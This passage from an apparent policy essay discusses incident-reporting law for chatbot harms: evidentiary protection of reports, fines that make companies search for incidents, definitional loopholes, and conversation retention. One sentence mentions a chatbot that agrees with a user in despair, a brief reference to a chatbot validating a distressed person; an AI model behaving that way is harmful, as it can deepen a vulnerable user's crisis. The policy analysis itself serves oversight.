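Stronger protection would probably produce more reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the reports disclosed. But a company could put damaging facts into a protected report and then claim that the facts are secret too. US law on transport accidents offers a reasonable compromise. A plaintiff can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in a damages suit, but can use its investigators' factual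 findings. For chatbots, a law could protect the report's entry on causation and leave the conversation logs, settings and filter results available to the family.

A rule about evidence still can't protect a family whose evidence no longer exists, and Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear litigation sometimes keep fewer records.

### Reasons not to look

If a duty begins when a company knows about harm, the company can avoid the duty by not finding out. Suppose that a thorough search would uncover 20 serious cases a year, each costing $50,000 in legal fees and settlements. The search exposes the company to $1 million in costs. If the fine for not searching is also $1 million, but regulators catch only one offender in ten, the expected fine is $100,000. A company that considered nothing but money would not search. Regulators could reverse that calculation with a fine above $10 million, or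 by checking so often that evasion nearly always failed. (The sums leave out lawsuits that would arrive anyway, which give the company some reason to find problems early.)

Device law makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid learning about incidents. The FDA generally treats a manufacturer as aware of an event once any employee learns of it, and the manufacturer must then investigate and seek missing information. The EU's Code goes further by requiring companies to search for incidents. A chatbot law could combine these duties and also require companies to disclose how thoroughly they searched, including how many complaints they reviewed and how their filters performed on test messages written by outside clinicians. Readers could then distinguish a company that found no serious cases in 5,000 complaints from one that reported none because it had reviewed no complaints.

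Complaints deserve particular attention because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were technical failures that customers had good reason to report, whereas a user in despair has much less reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with her.

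Legislators also have to word the duty so that companies can't use its definitions to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the decryption key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this gap, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A duty that begins only when a company "knows" its chatbot contributed to a death leaves a similar gap, which the wording "has reason to suspect" would narrow.

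Deletion is harder to prevent than other ways of not looking for incidents, because it also protects privacy. An app that erases every conversation after seven days will rarely have evidence when a parent writes about an incident three weeks later, but it also has little for hackers to steal. A minimum retention period of perhaps six months, with encrypted storage and access only after a serious incident, would keep most of the evidence for cases like the invented one. It would also override the wishes of a user who deleted her messages because she wanted nobody to read them.
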